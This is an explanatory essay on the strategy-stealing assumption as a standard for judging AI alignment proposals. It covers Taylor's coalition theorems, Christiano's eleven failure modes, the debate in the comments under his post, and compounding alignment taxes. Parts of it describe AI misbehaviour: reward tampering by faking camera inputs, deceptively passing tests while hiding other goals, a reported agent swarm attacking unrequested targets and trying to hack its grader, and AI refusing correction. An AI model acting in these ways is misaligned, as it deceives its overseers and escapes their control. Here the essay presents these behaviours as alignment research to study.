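# The strategy-stealing assumption as a standard for judging AI alignment proposals

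## The argument that humans could keep their share of the future

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that a group of people could shape the distant future about as well as an AI with unwanted goals and comparable resources, and could decide afterwards what to use the resulting power for. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the claim its usual wording in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If it is roughly right, humanity need not lose the future to a few badly behaved AI systems, as long as people hold most of the world's resources and have AI that is just as good.

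An unaligned AI, as the term is used here, pursues goals that its users did not intend and would not endorse. The standard example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. An AI is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants it to do, a definition Christiano set out in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) and repeated on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers only motives. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges, is still aligned, and learning more about her would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

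### The 99-to-1 case

Christiano starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control the other 99%. Ideally, at least 99% of the universe's resources would end up serving things humans like, but a small, single-minded competitor might grow faster than everyone else. Christiano then divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and supposes that each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does. The 100 competitors are then alike in every way that affects the contest, so by symmetry each should expect 1% of the influence, and the human groups together should expect 99%.

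The figure is an average over possible outcomes, so it is compatible with a winner-take-all contest in which each competitor has a 1% chance of winning. Humans would then face a 1% risk of losing the whole future, rather than the certain loss of 1% of it.

The argument depends on the premise that the human groups are as effective as the AI, which comes from the strategy-stealing assumption. As Christiano words it, the assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Size here means share of resources, not headcount. An analogous strategy can differ from the AI's, provided it works as well.

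"Flexible" means that humans can decide later what to do with the influence. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips already has a use for any resources it gains. People don't know what they would do with vast resources, they disagree about it, and many of them expect to change their minds after more thought. They would start far behind if they had to settle the question before they could compete. Under the assumption they don't have to, because in the meantime they only need things that are useful for almost any purpose.

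In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, the researcher Jessica Taylor discusses convergent instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as getting money, that a broad range of final goals have in common. Most of them amount to gaining power. She also argues that, unless some disaster prevents everyone from settling space, the share of the cosmos open to humans should roughly match the share of power they hold when settlement begins.

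But there are different kinds of power, and a person who hasn't made up their mind may not know which kind to collect. In Taylor's example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and nobody knows which. Solar panels that absorb green light will be worth a lot if it turns green and little if it turns blue. An AI buying panels for an undecided user can copy the mix that everyone else buys. If 60% of all panels absorb green light, it puts 60% of the user's budget into green panels and 40% into blue. A user whose budget buys 1% of all the panels then owns 1% of the useful ones, whichever colour the sun turns. Someone who guessed the colour correctly would do better. The method also requires a decent estimate of what rivals are buying.

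The assumption is only about influence. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a persistent critic of his proposals, complained that people conflate this claim with a stronger one, that a proportional share of influence would also lead to an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim needs extra premises about human values and about what the universe permits. "Strategy-stealing assumption" will mean the narrower claim throughout.

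### Where the name comes from

In the theory of board games, a strategy-stealing argument proves that the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. It works for symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts, such as tic-tac-toe. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she were second. (If the strategy ever calls for the square she has already taken, she plays anywhere else and ignores that move instead.) Both players would then be certain to win, which is a contradiction, so no such strategy exists. John Nash used this reasoning in the 1940s for Hex, where ties are impossible and the first player must therefore have a winning strategy. The proof does not show what the winning moves are. It requires only that a strategy could be copied, so no player has to steal one or watch an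 opponent play. Christiano's assumption borrows little beyond this appeal to symmetry, since the struggle over the future has many players, no turns, and outcomes between winning and losing. Wei Dai noted that "stealing" makes some readers think of literal theft, and Christiano agreed that a better name for the associated research goal would be welcome.

### What Taylor's theorems prove

The mathematics behind the 99-to-1 case comes from Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each of $n$ players chooses an action, and an unknown fact about the environment, $X$, corresponds to the sun's colour. Player $i$ receives a share $s_i(X, A_1, \dots, A_n)$ of some prize. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". The game is also symmetric, meaning that players' identities don't affect their shares. If two players swap actions, they swap shares.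 A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly, possibly at random.

Her second theorem states the 99-to-1 argument exactly. For any whole number $k$ above 1, if a coalition contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, then, given the other players' policies, it has a policy that earns it an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$, whatever the value of $X$. The proof treats the outsiders as one group and divides the coalition into $k-1$ groups of the same size, perhaps with some players left over. Each of these groups picks its actions independently, using the same probabilities as the outsiders. The $k$ groups are then interchangeable, so their expected shares are equal. The outsiders can therefore expect at most $1/k$, and the rest goes to the coalition. Setting $k = 100$ gives the 99%.

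The result holds even if the majority knows nothing about $X$, because copying the outsiders' policy also copies whatever bets are built into it. The majority also doesn't need to be better organised than its opponents, since Taylor's construction only requires each of the 99 groups to coordinate internally as well as the one outside group does. A plan that relied on 99% of the world keeping a secret would be implausible because, as Taylor points out, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

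The majority also has to know the outsiders' policy, or at least the probabilities with which they act, whereas the board-game proof doesn't require anyone to know the strategy. The guarantee increases only in steps as a coalition grows, because $k$ is a whole number. Half the players can secure half the prize and two thirds can secure two thirds, but a coalition between those sizes is sure only of half. A commenter under Taylor's post observed that no better general guarantee is possible.

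A game with five players shows why. Each player stakes a fifth of the pot and picks red or blue, and those who picked the more popular colour forfeit their stakes to the others. Two players team up and pick different colours. If the other three all pick the same colour, one member of the pair is alone on the other colour and takes the whole pot. The three do best by splitting two and one, which leaves one winner on each team with half the pot apiece. So three fifths of the players get only half the pot, even if they see their opponents' choices first. This hardly matters at 99%, because the steps are very close together there and 99% is exactly on one. But it does mean that a majority can't keep its share in every symmetric game.

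The first theorem is narrower still. For any number of players and any small $\epsilon$, there exists a symmetric unit-sum game in which any majority coalition can get at least $1-\epsilon$ of the prize. Taylor proves this by constructing a game in which every player names a number from 1 to $k$, and those who named the most popular number split the prize evenly. The members of a majority can secretly agree on a random number and all name it. Outsiders can only guess that number, with a 1 in $k$ chance of being right, so with $k = 100$ they can expect at most 1% of the prize between them, even if they make up 49% of the players.

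Taylor uses the theorem to make a negative point, for which one example is enough. If a coalition of 49% can end up with almost nothing in some symmetric game, then no strategy guarantees minorities a decent share in all such games. This doesn't show that majorities generally take nearly everything. The result is mildly encouraging for humans if they hold 99% of the resources, but it would be bad news if they held 40%, because the second theorem would not guarantee them any share.

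The largest gap is between the model and the world. In the model, an action means the same thing whoever takes it, but in practice a good way of gaining resources depends on circumstances, such as whether there is a deposit nearby to mine. Taylor therefore suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, though she concedes that it isn't obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour this way in order to copy it. More basically, her theorems assume symmetry. The strategy-stealing assumption is that the real contest is close enough to symmetric, so evidence for it has to come from facts about how influence works, not from theorems that start from symmetry.

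### Why the real contest might be close to symmetric

Christiano begins by claiming that the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight different preferences carry in choosing among them. He thinks present decisions barely affect what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Settling space sooner would secure somewhat more resources, but our choices shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. He also expects groups with different preferences to move over time towards efficient outcomes, meaning those with no alternative that everybody would prefer, though he allows that bargaining can break down.

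If he is right on both counts, the future is something like a prize of fixed size, and the open question is how people and AIs divide it. This is the real-world counterpart of Taylor's unit-sum condition, which requires that the shares always add up to 1. Christiano notes that extinction is one large exception. If an actor can destroy the prize, the condition no longer holds.

Christiano then argues that preferences have influence today in large part because the agents who hold them control money and other resources. This kind of influence looks easy to copy. An aligned AI can follow an unaligned AI's business plan to the letter, he writes, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". The same seems true of most ways of gathering resources, since a mine or a trading strategy yields as much for one owner as for another. This is the strongest part of the argument, but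 it applies only to plans like these, so its importance depends on how much of the struggle for influence they make up.

Some plans work by helping others. For example, an agent might prefer to collaborate with those who share its values, which works better the more of them there are. A group can copy this plan if its values are at least as common as those of the agent it copies, so a majority can copy a minority but often not the reverse. Taylor's number-naming game is an extreme instance of this asymmetry, which favours humans when they hold a 99% share. Christiano adds that a large human coalition can do more than copy, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

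Other plans involve no resources at all. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, in which a clever manoeuvre promotes one set of values and has no equivalent for any other. No member can copy it individually, but the members as a group might keep the option of replacing the parliament with one that doesn't favour particular values. Christiano is unsure whether even this would restore the balance.

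Christiano acknowledges that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but considers it a good enough approximation to act on. He lists eleven ways it could fail before turning it into a goal for alignment research. The reasons above justify about that much confidence when the competition is for money and materials, but much less when it depends on threats or on institutions that someone can bias.

### The AI on the human side

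The bank-account example assumes that the humans have an AI able to carry out the plan. Intent alignment alone isn't enough for this, because an AI can try hard to serve its user and be bad at it. The aligned AI also has to be competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the unaligned AI that developers could build with the same technology. And if influence is to stay flexible, the user must keep control of it. This requires a corrigible AI, one that keeps its user informed and in control and accepts correction, so that a user who changes their mind about what the money is for can still redirect it.

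Making an AI aligned may put its developer at a disadvantage, called an alignment tax. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance relative to an unaligned baseline, the effort and expense of the alignment work, and the time it takes to turn a freshly trained model into one that is aligned enough to release. Leike warns that such taxes discourage developers from adopting alignment techniques, especially in highly competitive markets. In the 99-to-1 case, if the tax were large enough, each of the 99 human groups would no longer be a match for their rival, and the argument from symmetry would fail.

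## What the standard asks of an alignment scheme

### Three uses of one name

The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that people can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. People use it as a premise so that they can argue for a particular AI design without first defending the claim. Researchers also treat it as a goal and try to build things that would make it true.

Wei Dai raised the problem in the comments under Christiano's post. The word "assumption" made him think that Christiano was taking a proposition for granted and deriving consequences from it. But Christiano seemed to be recommending work that would make the proposition true. Wei Dai thought this was good advice only if people could get most of what they really want by matching their rivals' strategies, and if putting them in a position to do so wasn't too hard. Otherwise, he would rather see researchers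 try something else, such as gaining enough of a lead to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI, or getting governments to work together to prevent it.

Christiano replied that he had meant the strategy-stealing assumption as a premise. Someone might defend an alignment scheme by arguing that, under this assumption, the resulting AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. He had been writing up another argument that needed the premise and decided it was interesting enough to discuss separately. But to conclude that the outcome would be acceptable, such a defense also needs the stronger claim that Wei Dai wanted people to distinguish from this assumption.

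Wei Dai gave an example of how people could win a fair share of influence and still end up with a bad future. Some very important decisions may have to be made early, as measured by how much computation an agent has done rather than by clock time. People who put these decisions off while they race for resources could win their full share but decide too late. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, took the decisions to be bargains with civilisations we can't contact, in which each side has to reason about what the other would do. He thought that only computation spent learning about such bargains counts, so an AI could safely work on better cooling systems for computers during the race. But he allowed that bargaining with AIs on Earth might teach it something relevant. In that case, people could hand the decisions to an AI that had learned nothing from the race.

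### The lowered goalposts

At the end of his post, Christiano writes that the assumption lets him formalise some "lowered goalposts" he had discussed before, under which researchers only have to ensure that AI is compatible with strategy-stealing. He calls this an important part of why he thinks they can solve alignment.

The higher goal is an AI that understands what people ultimately value and works directly to bring it about. In the comments, Wei Dai prefers this kind of AI because it could correct for its user's mistakes. To build one, somebody would have to work out what humans value, or find a reliable way for the AI to do so, before giving the AI much power. Christiano thinks estimating someone's values and optimising the estimate is much worse than pursuing what the user wants. He suggests that one natural way for the AI to do this is to get into a good position to influence the world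 and ask the user later what they want.

"Later" could be a long time away. In an earlier remark that Wei Dai quotes, Christiano called the approach an interim solution and expected people to replace it before they use most of the universe's resources, "say within 1000 years". He was discussing priors, the beliefs a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence. An AI with the wrong priors could misjudge which resources will turn out to be useful. Under the interim plan, the AI doesn't need the correct priors at the start, provided its users don't lose influence while they look for them.

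Wei Dai quoted the remark because it answered his own objection. He had imagined an unaligned AI using up resources useful for human goals to get ones that suit its own goal. An aligned AI that did the same would leave its users with the wrong assets by the time they knew what they wanted. But if they work out what they want within a thousand years, nearly everything in the universe will still be untouched, so acquiring the wrong assets in the meantime does them little harm.

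So researchers can postpone the very hard questions of what people value and what an AI should believe to begin with. But they still have to make aligned AIs as capable as the unaligned AIs of the day. If the unaligned ones plan better than any human, the aligned ones must too.

### The standard stated exactly

An alignment scheme is a method intended to produce aligned AI. Under the strategy-stealing standard, a scheme is adequate only if its users can gain flexible influence as effectively as an unaligned AI with equal resources.

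The users can be any group of people, including people who have no idea what they want in the long run. A scheme that works only for one unusually competent company isn't enough, because the 99-to-1 argument depends on each of the 99 human groups keeping up with the unaligned AI. Their rival is any unaligned AI that someone could build with the same technology, whatever its goal, so beating only the unaligned systems that happen to exist doesn't meet the standard. Both sides start with equal resources, so a scheme doesn't have to help a group with 1% of the world's wealth beat one with 10%.

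The standard ultimately concerns influence over the distant future, meaning how much of it goes the way the unaligned AI wants and how much of it the users are still free to direct. Money is a poor proxy for either, since Wei Dai counts control of strategic locations, technologies that take years to develop, and reputations as "resources" too. Christiano adds that the AI should gather the kinds of resources its user values, without causing what the user would consider serious harm. An AI that made its user rich by means the user abhors would therefore not meet the standard.

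One can write the comparison in symbols, though Christiano doesn't. Let $F(S, r)$ be the share of the long-run future that people using scheme $S$ can expect to be free to direct, if they start with resources $r$. Let $G(U, r)$ be the share that an unaligned AI $U$ could expect to steer towards its own goal from the same start. The scheme meets the standard if

$$F(S, r) \gtrsim G(U, r)$$

for every $U$ that the same technology allows. The sign means "at least roughly as large as".

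Nobody can measure $F$ or $G$, so in practice evaluators look for reasons the users would fall behind. Some of these reasons have nothing to do with the users' AI. For example, if the rival can profit from threatening to release a plague and the users can't, no alignment scheme passes the test as written. But Christiano's wording, that AI should be *compatible* with strategy-stealing, suggests a fairer reading. Under this reading, both sides have the same opportunities, and a scheme fails if its users do worse because of the AI it gives them. This reading makes the standard useful to AI designers.

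### Matching a search instead of copying moves

The name suggests an AI that watches its rival and copies it. Wei Dai objected that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that the aligned AI couldn't observe, or that its users couldn't understand. An AI that copies its rival also always acts after it, which is too late if the rival's strategy is a surprise attack.

Christiano answered that the aligned AI "just uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI originally used to find that strategy", rather than literally copying the strategy. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable business by searching through millions of plans, an aligned AI with an equally good search should find that business, or another just as profitable, without knowing its rival exists. This is closer to the board-game proof, where nobody watches an opponent either. Wei Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would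 be a better name.

One objection is that an unaligned AI searches for ways to achieve a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, while the aligned AI has no such goal and so can't literally run the same procedure. Christiano agreed, and said that the assumption is about this gap. It is a bet that any good plan for shaping the distant future can be translated into a plan for gaining influence that people can use as they choose.

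Christiano expects the aligned AI to look directly for a plan that is good for its user, though, so it doesn't have to do any translating. In the worst case, where it understands nothing about the user, it should still do no worse than an AI that looks for strategies useful for a wide variety of long-term goals. It can also discover different but equally useful facts from its rival about how to gain influence, as long as it is equally good at finding them.

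There is a case where the difference between copying and searching matters a great deal. Suppose that an AI, B, can't ask its user how likely some statement is, so it adopts the prior of the AIs around it. Wei Dai describes how a hostile AI, A, could exploit this:

1. A searches for a statement on which B can't consult its user, and which, if true, would make A likely to win a war against B.
2. A adopts a high prior for that statement and waits for B to copy it.
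3. B now expects to lose a war, so A can negotiate a deal that greatly favours A.

Christiano wasn't sure he had understood the example, but thought his earlier answer applied. If B's beliefs come from its own equally good reasoning, A can't make B hold a belief simply by adopting it. This answer has a weakness, because copying is attractive for exactly the questions B has no good way to settle itself. In Taylor's solar panel example, the undecided user was safe because the AI copied the market.

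Matching a rival's search also requires the user to let the AI act on what it finds. Wei Dai doubts that an AI that defers to its user's judgement can plan as well as one that doesn't. The definition of the standard doesn't settle that dispute, since it requires only that the AI find plans as good as its rival's, by any method.

### What the standard leaves out

The test includes no theory of human values, and it doesn't require a user's values to be consistent or different users to agree. Leaving these out is the purpose of the lower standard, but it means a scheme can pass without anyone having made progress on what a good future would look like.

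Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a good future either. People who keep 99% of the influence might use it badly, and even if they use it well, they have lost the other 1%. Shawn Hu, in *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), notes that whether 99% of the best possible outcome is acceptable is a question for moral philosophy. Christiano, in Hu's view, simply accepts that it is. On some moral views, the lost 1% could matter more than its size suggests, for example if the AI that controls it uses it to create suffering.

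The standard also offers no protection from misuse, because a scheme that meets it makes AI useful to whoever owns it. Wei Dai observed that some people want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs with that aim, which might be perfectly aligned with their users. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and thought the case might deserve separate treatment. He also worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". Researchers could know exactly how to align AI and still lose influence this way, if enough people preferred to build something else. He said this failure of strategy-stealing probably belonged in the post as well.

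### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

The table sorts the failures Christiano lists by who could do most about each one. His own list isn't ordered by cause or remedy, and he says only that either a technical solution or some kind of coordination might address them. The sorting is this report's judgement, and some entries could move, but the assessments in the last column are his.

| Who could repair it | Failure | How people fall behind | Christiano's assessment |
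|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's designer | AI alignment | Developers can build smart AI but can't make it serve people | The most important failure |
| The AI's designer | Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what the user wants, and with it what the user's AI does | Isolation would work, but people may refuse it |
| Only society | Value drift over generations | People hand power to successors with different values | The clearest failure in history, but a lesser worry now |
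| Only society | Other alignment problems | Institutions pursue agendas of their own | Real, but less worrying than AI |
| Only society | Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies win converts more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
| Only society | Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Unsure, possibly a big deal |
| Only society | Recklessness | Some agents accept risks of extinction that others won't | Not a big deal |
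| Only society | Short-term unity and coordination | AIs with explicit goals form coalitions more easily than people do | Probably not a big problem |
| Only society | Other preferences | People spend on the present what a rival invests | Mostly small, but he isn't confident |
| Nobody | Human fragility | People must stay alive to tell their AI what they want | Extreme protection would work and is almost certainly unnecessary |
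| Nobody | Weird stuff with simulations | Some influence may run through simulated civilisations | No clear reason to expect a failure |

Vulnerability to persuasion is a problem for the designer because the designer can choose whom the AI answers to. Christiano mentions a hypothetical, more secure version of the user, whom a manipulator would presumably find harder to reach. Shelters and medicine can reduce people's physical fragility but not remove it, so an AI that serves living people will always have something to protect that an AI that makes paperclips doesn't. Nobody knows whether the simulations create a problem that needs fixing.

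A designer who fully met the standard would therefore deal with two of the eleven rows. This is a better result than the count suggests, because Christiano considers one of those rows the most important, but it is still far from making the assumption true.

The reviewer TurnTrout complained that the eleven failures read like a "grab-bag of considerations" and wanted to know what they had in common. Finnveden offers a grouping by cause. Some goals are simply easier to gather influence for. If progress towards a goal is easy to check, then it is easier to build an AI that pursues it and easier to build an institution that does, and simple goals are also easier to coordinate around. Other failures arise because the struggle isn't zero-sum, so that one side can gain by threatening to shrink the prize. The rest come from the fact that humans want things besides long-run influence, such as staying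 alive and staying in touch with each other. (His grouping omits value drift and simulations.)

This grouping does not follow the table, because the advantage of easily checked goals appears in AI, in institutions and in politics, and a designer can fix it only in AI. But a solution for AI might also apply elsewhere. Christiano is somewhat optimistic that the same general principles will help to align both AIs and institutions.

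Christiano estimates the size of one of the failures. In his example, unaligned AI has 1% of the resources and devotes all of it to influencing the future, while humans have 99% and devote a tenth of theirs. The humans then invest 9.9 units to the AI's 1, so the AI's share is 1/10.9, or about 9%, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and notes that a majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this "too glib". If people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, a one-time loss could still deprive them of much of what the universe could have offered.

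### Whether a false assumption can serve as a standard

Christiano thinks the assumption is false but close enough to the truth that people can "basically act as if it's true" and then consider the risk from each failure separately. This is like solving a physics problem without friction and then correcting the answer, and it works if the corrections are small.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Zvi's 2019 Reviews*, praised Christiano's post as even-handed but found it odd that it ended by calling the assumption mostly true, when it had persuaded him that the assumption was mostly false. He read it as showing that an unaligned force would have many strategic and tactical advantages, enough to gain influence out of proportion to its resources even in close to ideal conditions. The events of 2020 had also made him doubt that conditions would be anywhere near ideal.

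A comment under Hu's post, apparently by the researcher Steven Byrnes, is blunter. The commenter accepts the reasoning in the 99-to-1 argument and thinks Christiano's details are excellent, but would have concluded instead that the assumption is more or less totally false and not worth anyone's time. The commenter argues that unaligned AIs could start wars and pandemics that harm humans far more than AIs, while humans would be bickering among themselves, obeying laws and taboos, and using AIs that safety measures had made less capable.

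This seems to be the more common view among readers who gave an opinion. A poll attached to Christiano's post asked how likely it is that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 people who answered, 18 gave a probability below 50%, and the median was 28%. Mowshowitz gave 17% and Byrnes 20%. TurnTrout, who called the concept useful, gave 45%, and the highest answer was 75%. The respondents were self-selected readers of one forum, so their answers are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. Still, many people who took the idea seriously didn't accept Christiano's verdict.

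Hu doubts that anyone could make the assumption true, because that would involve solving many other problems first. He would still use it to manage intuitions about competition. In many contests success depends on a single resource, and identifying it often makes a strong policy obvious, without any need to steal one. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who supervised Hu's work, is more enthusiastic. He nominated Christiano's post for a review of the year's best and called the assumption a great framework for analysing what it takes to make AI go well, because the ways it fails help reveal the problems that need solving.

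Hubinger can say this and agree with Mowshowitz about the facts, because the standard has two uses and only one of them depends on the assumption being true. That use treats a scheme's passing as sufficient and infers that the future will be fine, as Christiano does in his reply to Wei Dai. The inference requires that the assumption hold at least approximately and that a fair share of influence be enough. Any of the other failures could make people lose even with excellent aligned AI, so if Mowshowitz is right, the inference is bad.

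A scheme fails the standard if its AI is worse at gaining influence than an unaligned AI would be. Rejecting the scheme for that reason treats passing as a necessary condition, which doesn't require the strategy-stealing assumption to be true. If people are already at a disadvantage because they are fragile and badly coordinated, a weaker AI puts them further behind. The critics' reasons for thinking the assumption false are mostly reasons to avoid handicapping humans further.

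Even as a necessary condition, the standard applies only where people have to compete. A majority that could reliably find and stop unaligned AI would not need to match it, and might do very well with safe systems that are somewhat weaker. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an alignment research newsletter, raised a related doubt about the starting point. He agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their share, but he was "a little confused" about how the world would get there. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and there he expects the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. He could imagine the 99-to-1 case arising if people had mostly solved the problem and a few unaligned systems appeared by accident or through malice.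 Meeting the standard would help most in that fairly specific case.

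## Why the standard favours AI that is both obedient in intent and competitive

The case for the standard is easiest to test as a list of numbered steps:

1. When AIs become able to compete for influence over the long-run future, humans hold most of the world's resources.
2. Their AIs try to do what they want, and one thing they want is influence that they can direct later.
3. Those AIs are about as capable as any unaligned AI that someone could build with the same technology.
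4. For any plan by which an unaligned AI gains influence, an equally well-resourced group of humans has one that gains about as much flexible influence.
5. Therefore humans keep roughly their original share, and can settle later what they value.

Step 4 is the strategy-stealing assumption. An AI designer can do little about it or about step 1, but steps 2 and 3 describe the AI itself. In step 2, the AI is obedient in the sense that it tries to do what its user wants, which is different from following instructions to the letter.

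### Testing the premises

Step 1 looks secure because it is true now. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from a world in which humanity has 100% of the power and examines how AI systems could end up with all of it. Humanity would first have to give up some power irreversibly, and since it presumably doesn't want to, it would have to do so by mistake.

The mistake could be large and sudden, though. Suppose that the 99 human groups all use AIs trained by the same method, and that the method gives the AIs a wrong goal that shows only in unusual circumstances. When those circumstances arrive, the AIs managing 99% of the world's resources all start pursuing that goal. Christiano described a correlated failure of this kind in 2018. The humans would go from 99% to almost nothing without being outcompeted, so keeping the starting share in step 1 depends on the alignment in step 2.

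An unaligned AI could also seize resources. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises this possibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development. He discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, people could own most of the world's computers and still not control them when the contest begins.

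Step 2 allows the AI to be wrong about what its user wants, like the assistant who bought apples. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask the user by weighing how much the choice matters to them, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. An aligned AI might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So step 2 has to hold for each generation of AI, including those that earlier AIs helped to design.

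If step 2 fails and the AIs are competitive, step 5 fails completely. The AIs gain influence as fast as anyone, but not for their users, and their skill makes them harder to stop. If step 3 fails and the AIs are aligned, people stay in charge of a shrinking share of influence. They can still settle their values later, but will have less influence to act on them. In an intermediate case, an AI works competently for whatever its user wanted when she switched it on, but accepts no correction afterwards. She keeps her share of influence but can't redirect it if she changes her mind.

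Each property therefore protects a different part of the conclusion, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

### The unaligned benchmark

To decide whether an AI satisfies step 3, a designer needs something to compare it with. In 2018, the year before he stated the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano described a way to make this comparison. The designer picks a specific recipe for building very capable AI, called the unaligned benchmark, ignoring whether the result would be safe. The designer then works out how it would cause trouble and looks for a variant that does nearly as well without doing anything terrible.

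Christiano keeps several benchmarks in mind, and the one he sets out has three parts that developers train together:

- A model of the world predicts what the AI will observe after each action it might take.
- A reward model predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and predicted observations. It learns from scores that people give to the sequences the system considers most promising.
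- A planner searches ahead through possible actions for sequences with high predicted scores, and learns to propose better ones. It works roughly like AlphaZero, the program from the company DeepMind that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself.

Christiano finds it plausible that this system, with powerful enough neural networks, would decisively outcompete humans, because it could search through long, intricate plans that no person would think of.

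He also thinks it would be unsafe, for two reasons. The first is its objective. People can't follow the reasoning behind each action of a system much smarter than they are, so they have to score its plans by whether the predicted results look good. But making results look good is often easier than making them good. For example, the AI could feed false pictures to its own cameras, or arrange for an outside attacker to do so. A search for highly rated plans will tend to find such tricks, if they exist, because they are easy ways to get a high rating.

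Second, the trained system may not even pursue that objective. Many networks would score well in training, and some encode other goals. An AI with one of those goals might have learned that appearing helpful is useful for now. It would pass every test it recognised as a test and behave differently when it had a chance to achieve its own goal.

Working from a concrete recipe makes the standard much easier to apply. "As capable as any unaligned AI" is too vague to check, but a designer can ask how much capability a safety measure takes away from this system. Suppose a developer lets the planner look only one step ahead, so that people can follow everything it does. That would remove many of the tricks, but it would also remove the long search that made the system formidable, so the scheme would fail. A scheme that passes against one recipe may not pass against a better one found next year,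 so a designer has to keep updating the comparison.

Christiano also argues that the further aligned AI falls short of the benchmark, the more pressure everyone will feel to give up on aligned AI and take their chances with unaligned AI. Step 3 can therefore fail either because people with weak aligned AI lose to an unaligned rival or because they abandon it before any rival appears.

### How much of a handicap people can afford

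Most safety measures make an AI at least slightly less competitive, so it matters how large a disadvantage is acceptable. That depends mostly on whether the disadvantage compounds.

Suppose that humans begin with 99 units of resources to the unaligned AI's 1, that both grow exponentially, and that the AI's continuous growth rate is higher by a constant $g$ per year. After $t$ years the ratio of the AI's resources to the humans' is

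$$\frac{A(t)}{H(t)} = \frac{e^{gt}}{99}.$$

The two sides are equal when $e^{gt} = 99$, or $t = \ln(99)/g$. Since $\ln(99)$ is about 4.6, they become equal after about 460 years if the gap is one percentage point ($g = 0.01$), and after about 46 years if it is ten points.

Christiano's saving example, by contrast, amounts to a one-off handicap, a single tenfold cut in what humans invest. The AI's share rises to about 9% and stays there if both sides then grow at the same rate.

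| Handicap on the human side | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources cut tenfold, once | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Growth slower by 0.1 points | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Growth slower by 1 point | 98% | 97% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Growth slower by 10 points | 40% | 0.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

For the first century, people would be better off with the one-point gap than with the tenfold cut, but after 1,000 years the gap would leave them with almost nothing. That timescale matters because Christiano was willing to let people take up to about 1,000 years to replace his interim approach. To hold at least 90% for that long, they would have to keep the gap to about 0.24 points or less.

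That is why the standard penalises a recurring burden more heavily than a one-time burden. Jan Leike's three alignment taxes differ in whether they recur. The large engineering effort needed to make a kind of AI safe is a one-time burden if later models can reuse it. A permanent loss of performance compounds when people use the AI to do research or invest, because its output feeds into the next round of growth. Extra time before release is a one-time burden for a single model but recurs if every new model needs it.

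The saving example describes a one-off loss if people set aside a tenth of what they own at the start and leave it to grow, but it could also describe people who spend nine tenths of each year's returns. In that case, if full reinvestment yields 5% a year, people's wealth grows at 0.5% while the AI's grows at 5%, and the AI catches up in about 102 years. Christiano's relaxed view of the problem depends on people saving in the first way.

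A competitive disadvantage also matters sooner when the economy grows faster. In an economy growing at 3% a year, losing a tenth of one's growth rate creates a gap of 0.3 percentage points, and a faster-growing rival would take about 1,500 years to reach parity. If AI pushes growth to 100% a year, the same proportional loss creates a gap of ten percentage points, and the rival would reach parity in 46 years.

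These figures assume that the gap never closes and that resources convert directly into influence. Neither is certain. People might close the gap by copying their rival's inventions, and growth has to slow once unclaimed resources run out. The model is useful for distinguishing the kinds of handicap, but it isn't a forecast.

### The rival target

A designer could instead try to build an AI that works out what humans value and acts on it directly. The AI would pursue people's preferences-on-reflection, meaning what they would want after getting better information and thinking more, rather than what they say they want now.

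Wei Dai prefers an AI that already knows what to aim for because it would correct its user's mistakes. Such an AI would also have less reason to keep the user alive and safe from manipulators as a source of instructions, and it could make decisions that can't wait for people to finish thinking.

An AI that acts on an estimate of its user's values and accepts no correction needs that estimate to be right in advance, because any error will last. An obedient AI with the same wrong estimate does damage only until its user notices and corrects it, provided she still can and the damage is reversible.

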